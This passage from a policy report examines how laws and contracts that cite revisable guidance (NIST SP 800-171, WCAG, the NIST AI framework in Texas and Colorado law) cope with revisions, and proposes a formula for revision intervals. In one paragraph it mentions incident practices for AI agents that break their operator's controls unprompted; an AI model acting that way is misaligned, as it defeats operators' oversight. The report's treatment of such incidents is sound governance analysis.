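Defenders of moving references usually argue that the issuer isn't making law. NIST would revise its guidance whether or not a statute referred to it, and a legislature that chose to rely on NIST's expertise can stop doing so. This argument is stronger for a safe harbour than for a duty, because a company can ignore a safe harbour's guidance and still obey the law. It is also stronger for technical details, such as the length of an encryption key, than for much AI guidance. For example, the White House order to remove several topics from the NIST AI framework was a political decision, and a moving reference would extend its effects to anyone relying on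 the framework.

### The defense contractors' standard

NIST's SP 800-171 tells companies how to protect sensitive but unclassified government information, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. It binds a company only when a contract cites it, as a standard Defense Department clause does. The clause names no revision, and the department read it as requiring the most current one, according to Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024). ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation* explains that this meant the version in effect when the department invited bids, unless the contracting officer authorized another. The required revision could therefore change from one contract to the next, but not during a contract.

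In spring 2024 NIST was about to publish Revision 3, but the proposed rules for the certification program the department was building, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), named Revision 2. According to *Crisis Averted*, by Summit 7, a company that sells compliance services, contractors would have had to implement Revision 3 for the clause while maintaining Revision 2 for the certificate. A grace period would only have postponed the double work until the department rewrote the certification rules.

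On 2 May 2024 the department issued a class deviation, an exception to its own contracting rules, that tied the clause to Revision 2. NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May and marked Revision 2 withdrawn the same day, according to Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*.

The department wanted to give industry time for "a more deliberate transition", a phrase quoted in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Department of Defense Issues Class Deviation Delaying Application of NIST SP 800-171*. *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the deviation as the department retaking control over its own contracts. Both descriptions seem right, since the department had let another agency set its contract terms and took that power back when the timing became inconvenient.

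The deviation saved contractors a good deal of work. Revision 3 has 97 requirements, down from 110 in Revision 2, but is not easier to meet, partly because NIST merged some of the old requirements. Snodgrass (2026) estimates in *CMMC Update*, a newsletter from a consultant and certified assessor, that Revision 3 takes about 30% more work. Lockheed Martin told suppliers in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* (2024) that they could stay focused on Revision 2.

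But the deviation lasts until the department rescinds it, so contractors knew which version applied but not for how long. In 2025 the department published its values for the settings that Revision 3 leaves to each agency, such as how long a computer can sit idle before it locks. Nagel and Desai (2025), lawyers at Holland & Knight, took this to mean that the department would adopt Revision 3 soon. A contractor who acted on their reading would have spent money on a version that the standard defense clause still doesn't require. A fixed reference makes a company's duties less likely to change this year, but companies still have to guess when officials will replace it.

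#### Two versions in 2026

The civilian side of government may now create the double work that the department avoided in 2024. On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the purchasing rules for the whole federal government, proposed security rules for nearly all contractors that handle the same kind of information. Its January 2025 draft required Revision 2, but the new one requires Revision 3, National Law Review reports.

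This is also a fixed reference, so contractors wouldn't have to track later NIST updates unless the government changed the rule (Cozen O'Connor, *Start Spreading the News*, 2026). But a company that sells to both defense and civilian agencies might have to comply with both revisions, even though each rule is clear by itself (McDermott, *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down*, 2026). The civilian rules were close to completion in early October (Starks, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, 2026).

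The Defense Department plans its own move to Revision 3. In July, Snodgrass quoted a planned amendment that would set a deadline and a transition period. Reinhart reports in *CMMC and NIST Rev 3* that the government's regulatory agenda had targeted that month for the rule, but the department didn't publish it.

Instead, on 13 July, the department suspended the next phase of CMMC, in which outside assessors were to start certifying contractors on 10 November. Its reasons included the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors, according to McDermott. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. In September a memo ordered contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from contracts. This made the suspension harder to reverse,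 according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). By late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the program (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

Contractors still have to meet Revision 2, but they now mostly assess themselves, with the government checking some of them. A company that paid to prepare for an outside assessment may have lost some of that money, though McDermott thinks the documentation could still be useful for self-assessments. Subcontractors may need the certificate anyway, because many of the large companies they supply already require it.

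Relying on self-assessment also makes symbolic compliance easier. Washington Technology reports that the contractor Logzone gave itself a nearly perfect score, which a government audit found wildly inaccurate. Logzone paid roughly $500,000 in June to settle the matter. One case can't show how common this is, and there seem to be no published figures on whether contractors' security improved or declined after the department froze the reference.

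Contractors may also struggle to find out what currently applies. The department posts its deviations as separate memos rather than in the text of its regulations. Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* says this makes them hard to keep up with. Someone who read only the regulation would find a moving reference and might conclude that Revision 3 applied.

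For AI, the SP 800-171 case is most useful as an example of the choice officials face when NIST revises a text they have cited. The costs may differ, because an assessor can score the requirements in SP 800-171 one by one, while the AI framework mostly describes processes.

### Accessibility rules for websites

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) explain how to make websites usable by people with disabilities. The World Wide Web Consortium published version 2.0 in December 2008, version 2.1 in June 2018 and version 2.2 in October 2023. The guidelines are voluntary, but several American regulations require compliance with a specific version.

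Regulations that name a version are often out of date almost immediately. Federal agencies had to meet version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines on their websites from January 2018, and version 2.1 appeared five months later with 17 additional criteria, some of them for people using phones. In April 2024 the Justice Department required state and local governments to meet version 2.1, although version 2.2 had come out six months earlier.

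The delay does less harm here than in the defense case because the consortium keeps its versions compatible. A page that meets version 2.2 also meets 2.1 and 2.0, so a city can build its website to the newest version and still satisfy a rule that names an older one. It can also reuse nearly all the work it paid for on the earlier version. A defense contractor can't rely on meeting Revision 3, because the department still assesses contractors against the 110 requirements of Revision 2.

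When a law or contract names one version of a guidance document and later versions stay compatible with it, the named version works as a minimum that organizations can exceed. Few AI guidance documents offer this compatibility. Australia's new guidance seems to have dropped at least two of the old standard's requirements, so a law that named the old version could have penalized a company for following the new one.

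### The Texas AI law

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of AI uses, mostly intentional ones, such as deploying a system to discriminate unlawfully. It refers to NIST in a provision on when a company can't be found liable.

The provision protects a company that discovers a violation in one of several ways, so following NIST's guidance is not enough by itself. The company can discover the violation through complaints from other people, through testing, or by following guidelines from state agencies, whether or not it follows NIST's guidance. Discovery through an internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with "the most recent version" of a NIST document or with another nationally or internationally recognized risk framework for AI.

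The NIST document is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, not the core framework. This is a bit odd, because the law covers all kinds of AI and NIST wrote the profile for systems that generate content.

Suppose a company's internal audit finds that a manager deliberately set up its hiring software to reject older applicants. To be protected, the company would need to show that it substantially complied with the latest profile or another recognized framework. It wouldn't need to show this if one of its engineers had found the same problem by testing the software. The company could also avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation within 60 days of a notice from the attorney general, so the protection is probably most useful for violations that can't be cured, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

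#### What the NIST revision would do

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the core framework. The Texas law refers only to the profile, so a new core framework wouldn't by itself change the conditions for protection. But the profile's suggested actions are tied to the categories of version 1.0, so NIST will probably have to update the profile if those categories change. NIST may also remove the profile's material on "information integrity" to carry out the White House order.

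A new profile would become the legal benchmark on the day NIST published it, since the Texas law sets no transition period. The law also doesn't specify whether a company must match the version in effect when the violation happened, when the company discovered the violation, or when the case reached court. The word "substantially" gives the company some room, and a revision that only deletes suggestions probably wouldn't hurt a company that had followed them all. A revision that added suggestions would be riskier, especially for a small firm that needs a year or more to catch up.

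Ohio handled this better in its 2018 data breach law, which gives a legal defense to companies whose security programs follow certain frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. When an issuer revises a framework, companies have a year to adjust.

A change of title could also cause trouble, because the Texas law identifies the profile by its full name and NIST has started replacing "AI" with "SI" in at least one draft. A court would probably treat a renamed profile as the latest version of the old one, but a defendant might have to argue the point.

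A company that wants a steadier basis for its protection could follow ISO/IEC 42001, which has a more predictable review schedule and should count as an internationally recognized framework. This option also weakens the objection to the moving reference, since NIST can't take the protection away from a company that relies on a different framework. The objection still has some force because ISO is a private body and could change its standard too.

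### The Colorado AI law

Colorado's 2024 AI act also used a moving reference, but to the core framework. It would have given companies a defense if they found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. A revision to the core framework would therefore have changed the defense immediately.

That would have been awkward, because the act was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating against people, and the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Federal officials could have changed a benchmark in a state law they opposed, without a vote in Colorado. The effect might have been small, since the framework also treats harmful bias as a risk and the order doesn't mention that part.

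Colorado's act never took effect. The state first postponed its start from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit, the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May, before the June date (Morrison Foerster (2026)). The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them rights over those decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

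Mondaq reports that the replacement drops the old act's requirements for risk-management programs and yearly impact assessments. GLACIS (2026), which sells AI compliance services, says that following the NIST framework is still good practice but no longer a legal defense in Colorado.

Companies that had adopted the framework to qualify for that defense lost the legal benefit, even though NIST hadn't changed the core text. Their inventories and tests are still useful, and may help in Texas if their program also meets the profile or another recognized framework. Documents prepared only to prove compliance in Colorado are much less useful.

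## Setting the pace of AI guidance revision

Revising guidance every few months wastes much of the work organizations do to follow it, while never revising it leaves them with advice about systems they no longer use. A simple formula can weigh these two problems against each other, but nobody has measured its inputs. The exact interval matters less than whether the issuer separates slow-changing duties, such as naming who is responsible for a system, from technical advice that goes out of date within months. NIST, the Australian government and the EU each divide their guidance in some way, but none promises to leave any part unchanged for a minimum period.

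### A formula for the interval

Suppose each revision costs an organization *K* hours of reading, rewriting and retraining. Between revisions the guidance goes out of date, and following it does less good. That harm can also be counted in hours, for example as the time staff spend on failures that newer advice would have prevented. If the harm is zero on publication day and grows by *d* hours a month every month, it averages *dT*/2 hours a month over an interval of *T* months. The revision work, spread over the same interval, comes to *K*/*T* hours a month. The total monthly burden is

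*K*/*T* + *dT*/2

A longer interval reduces the revision work and increases the harm. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*K*/*d*)

With 400 hours per revision and a *d* of 4, the best interval is √200, or about 14 months. If the guidance aged four times as fast, the best interval would halve to about 7 months. All figures used with the formula are illustrative.

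| Months between revisions | Revision work per year (hours) | Harm from outdated guidance per year (hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 800 | 144 | 944 |
| 12 | 400 | 288 | 688 |
| 14 | 343 | 336 | 679 |
| 24 | 200 | 576 | 776 |
| 36 | 133 | 864 | 997 |
| 60 | 80 | 1,440 | 1,520 |

The total changes little near the minimum. Waiting two years instead of 14 months adds only 14%, and doubling or halving the best interval always adds 25%. So an issuer with only rough guesses for *K* and *d* can still choose a reasonable interval, and can adjust it so that revisions fall on dates followers will remember.

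The formula also gives the rate of aging, *d*, that would justify a given interval. At 400 hours per revision, Australia's 13 months would be right if *d* were about 5, and the nearly four years that NIST's core text has lasted would be right only if *d* were about 0.4. The gaps of about two months between the White House's 2026 arrangements would need a *d* of around 200, fifty times the figure in the example. Guidance may age that fast for developers that release several models a year, but it doesn't for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool.

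### Splitting a text in two

Some parts of AI guidance age much faster than others. The advice to keep a list of AI systems will probably read the same in five years, while a recommended test for chatbots may be useless by next spring. Suppose an issuer puts the lasting advice in a core document and the rest in a technical annex. Revising the core takes 1,500 hours, because policies, contracts and training all depend on it, but its *d* is only 0.5. Revising the annex takes 100 hours, and its *d* is 3.

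| Text | *K* | *d* | Best interval | Yearly burden (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable core | 1,500 | 0.5 | 77 months | 465 |
| Technical annex | 100 | 3 | 8 months | 294 |
| Core and annex, revised separately | | | | 759 |
| The same content in one text | 1,600 | 3.5 | 30 months | 1,270 |

With a single text, the issuer would have to compromise on a revision every 30 months, which is too slow for the technical advice and needlessly fast for the rest. Revising the parts separately cuts the yearly burden by 40%. The burden would still be 31% lower if staff needed 200 hours for each annex revision because they had to check how it fits the core.

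Splitting a text into two parts saves nothing if the ratio of *K* to *d* is the same in both, because both parts have the same best revision interval. An issuer therefore gains little on this count from separate easy and advanced versions unless it also revises them at different times.

### What the formula leaves out

Organizations take time to adopt a new version. If they take *L* months, the advice they follow is always *L* months older than in the formula, which adds *dL* hours a month regardless of the interval between versions. With a *d* of 4, a six-month delay adds 288 hours a year. This delay doesn't change the best interval as long as organizations finish adjusting before the next version appears.

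Small firms may not finish adapting to one revision before the next arrives. A firm that can spare 20 hours a month needs 20 months for a 400-hour revision. Lengthening the interval between revisions to 20 months would raise the yearly burden in the formula by only 6%, which seems worthwhile. A separate annex also helps, since the same firm could complete 100 hours of work in five months.

The formula also adds up costs that different people bear. Followers do all the revision work, but much of the harm from outdated guidance falls on their customers and the public. An organization that counted only a quarter of the harm would prefer an interval of 28 months instead of 14. Followers who ask for slower revision, as card-accepting merchants and some American states have done, may be right about their own costs but still want too long an interval.

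Strategic behavior is harder to allow for. The formula counts the full *K* hours of work for every organization at each revision, but some organizations put off version-specific work when they expect another revision, as the investment rule predicts, and others comply only symbolically. Frequent revision then takes organizations less work than the formula suggests, but it also achieves less. Changing the revision interval also cannot stop companies that write their own safety frameworks from timing a revision to escape a rule that is about to constrain them.

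Correcting two other simplifications would favor shorter intervals. First, part of the work grows with the number of changes, so a longer interval postpones that part without reducing it. If that were true of half of the 400 hours, the best interval would fall from 14 months to 10. Second, guidance can become outdated suddenly, as when a new kind of system or a serious accident makes a page of advice wrong in a week. The 14 months in the example is best read as "a year or two", with some way to revise the guidance sooner.

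### The case for speed

The strongest evidence for fast revision is how quickly AI is improving. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow almost fifteenfold in 14 months.

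In January, METR (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 to 131 days, from 165 days on its previous set of tasks. The pace seems fairly well established. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias without more data, which is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people.

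Progress this fast makes some advice obsolete. A rule that a person must approve each step suits an assistant that works for a few minutes, but it defeats the purpose of an agent that works through a day's task alone. Recommended tests also become outdated. In January, METR reported that its newly updated test suite already had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Guidance that told companies to rely on that suite would have needed revising almost immediately.

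Most recommendations in AI guidance have little to do with how long a task a model can complete, so *d* does not rise in line with time horizons. If it did, the best interval would halve about every seven months, and issuers would soon be revising weekly, too often for anyone to follow the guidance.

Accountability duties that predate AI are unlikely to become outdated when a new model is released. The EU's code for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Record-keeping requirements have also been stable. The list of things to record about each AI system barely changed when Australia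 rewrote its standard.

Even guidance on a very new problem can keep its main points general. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, and it covers incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity and retaining evidence. The agencies warn that new technical solutions will "continue to reshape the details of implementation", but a company could probably keep a plan organized around the ten practices through several changes of monitoring software.

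The reply is convincing for a retailer but less so for a frontier developer, whose technical safeguards can fail against the next model. Human oversight is an intermediate case because the duty to have it is stable, but what counts as oversight changes whenever agents become able to work alone for much longer. This is a reason to put the duty in the core guidance and the method in an annex.

### Reviews planned in advance

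Policy scholars have studied a similar problem under the name planned adaptive regulation, meaning rules that include a plan for their own review. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) say this approach requires the government to commit in advance to reconsidering the policy from scratch and to make an organized effort to produce new evidence for that review.

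They looked for American examples and found 32 initiatives for reviewing existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Only five met both conditions. They couldn't confirm that agencies had ever carried out six of the others, which were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence on how the old ones had worked. Others collected the evidence but didn't use it. Staff at the highway safety agency, for example, didn't know of any rule that had changed because of its studies.

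The best-developed example is air pollution. Since 1980 the EPA has had to review its health standards for major pollutants every five years. EPA research staff summarize the science, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a change. Congress also funded a ten-year research program on fine particles to inform the coming reviews. As a result, the particle standard, which first covered all suspended particles, shifted to those under 10 micrometers and then to those under 2.5, which do more harm.

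Even this program ran late, and the EPA started several reviews only after opponents sued it. Nobody has grounds to sue over a voluntary text, so a promised review date for AI guidance is probably less reliable than one in a statute. Funding also affects how often guidance is reviewed. American nutrition guidelines went from routine reviews about every five years to occasional ones as steady federal funding ended.

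All five programs separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. In air safety, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to act on them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after some DC-10 cargo doors failed in flight and critics accused the government of resisting the board's advice.

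By this standard, AI guidance is only partly adaptive. NIST says it will review its risk framework regularly, and it planned a roadmap of priority research to improve the text. But the revision now under way began with a White House order to delete certain topics, which looks like change without learning. Australia's government consulted industry before replacing its guardrails, but seems to have published nothing on whether they had made AI systems safer.

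Companies that follow the incident practices notify the government and share information publicly after an incident, which could supply some of the missing evidence. An independent body that investigated those reports could tell NIST which advice had failed. But the reports are voluntary, and companies have obvious reasons to leave things out.

#### Dates or triggers

A review can start when a chosen condition is met instead of on a fixed date. *Decision-making triggers, adaptive management, and natural resources law and planning* examines the management of American public land and wildlife, where agencies sometimes commit in advance to a particular action if monitoring shows a particular result. An issuer of AI guidance could similarly promise to review its advice on human oversight once public models can complete half of all week-long tasks.

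The trigger would be imprecise. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a plausible error in the human completion times changes the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the review could therefore start about four months early or late. That is acceptable for an annex that would otherwise be reviewed only on a fixed yearly date. Triggers make less sense for the core, because organizations following the guidance need to know when it will change.

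#### What companies want from a review

IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a conference held by the International Risk Governance Council, describes the main objection to revising rules, which is that regulatory stability encourages investment and the prospect of revision can discourage it. Oye told the conference that firms dislike variability and worry that rules will only get stricter. McCray and colleagues had speculated that companies would rather have a poor rule than a changing one. The evidence on delayed investment suggests that this preference is partly justified.

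Conference participants also heard what can happen when rules are not revised. When metal casting was poorly understood, regulators required extra metal in cast parts as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. An equivalent AI rule would keep people checking outputs by hand long after better checks existed.

Writing a rule in general terms avoids some revisions. One discussion at the conference contrasted Britain's broad traffic offense of careless cycling, which courts can reinterpret as habits and technology change, with more detailed American rules. But someone has to reinterpret broad rules. Bank examiners did this for the American guidance on models, while an ordinary company with vague AI guidance has only its own lawyers to do so.

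### Making revisions easier to follow

Issuers can also reduce the work each revision requires. If a good crosswalk and a redline halved that work from 400 hours to 200, the best interval between revisions would shorten from 14 months to 10, and the yearly burden would fall by 29%. Documents that explain a change therefore make it reasonable to revise more often. An issuer that spent 300 hours on a crosswalk and saved 20 hours for each of 500 followers would save followers 10,000 hours in total.

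A crosswalk mainly helps followers renumber their paperwork, while a redline shows them changes that the issuer's summary leaves out. AI companies have left many changes out of their summaries of framework revisions. An issuer should publish both a crosswalk and a redline, along with a list of new requirements. It should also have a few followers test the crosswalk before it is published, which would probably have caught most of the faulty references in Australia's.

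Stable numbering would make much of the crosswalk unnecessary. If each requirement kept its number permanently, and the numbers of withdrawn requirements were never reused, company policies and contracts could safely cite requirements by number. The numbering would look untidy after a few revisions, but this is a minor drawback.

Fixed release dates help organizations decide when to invest, if the issuer keeps to them. The payment-card council's repeated mid-cycle versions show that this is hard. An issuer could limit emergency changes to the annex and promise not to change the core before its scheduled date. Most current promises, such as "no later than 2028" and "at least every two years," limit how old a text can get, but a company deciding whether to write a policy manual needs assurance about how soon the text could change. Britain's Financial Reporting Council gave companies such assurance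 about its governance code in 2016.

For voluntary guidance without certificates, a publisher can set a transition period with little more than a sentence on a web page. From such a notice, the Australian retailer's customers could have learned that its 2024 policies were still acceptable. The period should be long enough for slow followers, which in the example of the small firm means at least 20 months. With a longer period, however, companies and their suppliers may work to different versions for years.

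Support for old versions goes further, since the issuer keeps correcting a text after replacing it. This is useful if the old advice contains something dangerous, and it suits organizations with long contracts. But it divides the issuer's staff between two texts and gives followers a reason never to adopt the new one. It would be better to make the new version compatible with the old one, as the web accessibility guidelines do.

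Separate profiles, like NIST's for generative AI, reduce the number of organizations that have to read each change. But a profile depends on the framework it is based on. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's topic page on AI, last updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure under the current framework, which NIST is still revising. If the profile comes out first, NIST may have to redo part of it, and any power company that has adopted it would then have to update its own practices.

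### How NIST, Australia and the EU compare

| | NIST risk framework | Australia's guidance | EU code for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the issuer divides the text | Core, with profiles by subject | Short version and detailed version | Chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |
| Latest date for a review | 2028 | None | Every two years |
| Earliest date for a change | None | None | None |
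| What followers do after a revision | Move when they choose | Move when they choose | Decide whether to sign the new text |

NIST's arrangement comes closest to a stable core with an annex that is revised more often. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a separate document, is a good example of the annex. The draft that NIST released in November 2026 has the edition year in its number, so citations show which edition was used. The core is the problem, because the order to revise it came from outside NIST and has no end date.

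Australia's National AI Centre wrote the short version of its guidance for organizations just starting out with AI, which probably find it easier to read. But the centre published both versions on the same day, and both combine lasting duties with advice that will go out of date, so the next revision could disrupt users of both at once. Moving the lasting duties into a shared core and the detailed advice into an annex with its own revision schedule would be a modest change from the present design.

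The EU code is the most carefully planned of the three. The European Commission put the practices for models with systemic risk in their own chapter, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models, so it could revise that chapter often without affecting other developers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, may propose a streamlined way of updating it, and may issue guidance to clarify its concepts.

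The October 2026 report on responsibility for risk shows how clarification can replace revision. It interprets a single commitment and adds a detailed checklist for the measure that most needed clarifying, without changing the code's wording. A company that had read the measure differently may still have to reorganize, but the clause citations in its documents remain correct.

The code is weakest after an update, when the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new text. Signatories can also withdraw at any time. Companies are therefore never bound by words they haven't agreed to, which answers one objection to moving references. But each update also gives companies an occasion to leave, and frequent updates would create more of them. When the EU's disinformation code changed status, the large platforms dropped almost a third of their measures. The Office would probably do better to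 issue frequent clarifications and rarely reopen the text.

### What a compliance manager should do first

A compliance manager can't stop the guidance from changing, but can choose work that will stay useful when it does. The first job is to make a register of the organization's AI systems, with one named person responsible for each. Nearly every AI text includes this step in some form, and no later step is possible without it. The National AI Centre offers a free template. The Australian retailer could enter its chatbot and hiring software in an afternoon, then ask each department what else it uses, which usually takes longer and turns up unexpected systems.

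The next step is to decide which systems could do serious damage. The centre also has a screening tool for judging how much oversight each system needs. The retailer should almost certainly start with its hiring software, because a fault there could deny people jobs. It should test that system, keep the results, and record who can switch it off. These steps would be worth taking even if the guidance were withdrawn.

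Companies can then write their policies, arranged by subject and without clause numbers. A single spreadsheet can match each policy to the current clauses of whichever guidance the company follows. When a new version arrives, only the spreadsheet has to change at first. Contracts with suppliers should likewise state the duty itself, and name a version only if the customer or the law requires one.

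A company can reasonably check for new versions every three months and make most changes once a year. It can even skip some technical updates. In the example with an eight-month annex, adopting only every second edition adds about 70 hours of work a year, which a small team can tolerate. A company shouldn't skip a change that affects a legal defense, a contract or a system known to cause trouble, so someone has to read the changelog even in years when nobody acts on it.

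Companies can put off work that only serves to match one version's format until the issuer gives a date for the next version or a customer asks for the work. A company following the NIST framework today can therefore leave its paperwork on the sections due for deletion as it is and spend the time on the register and the tests.
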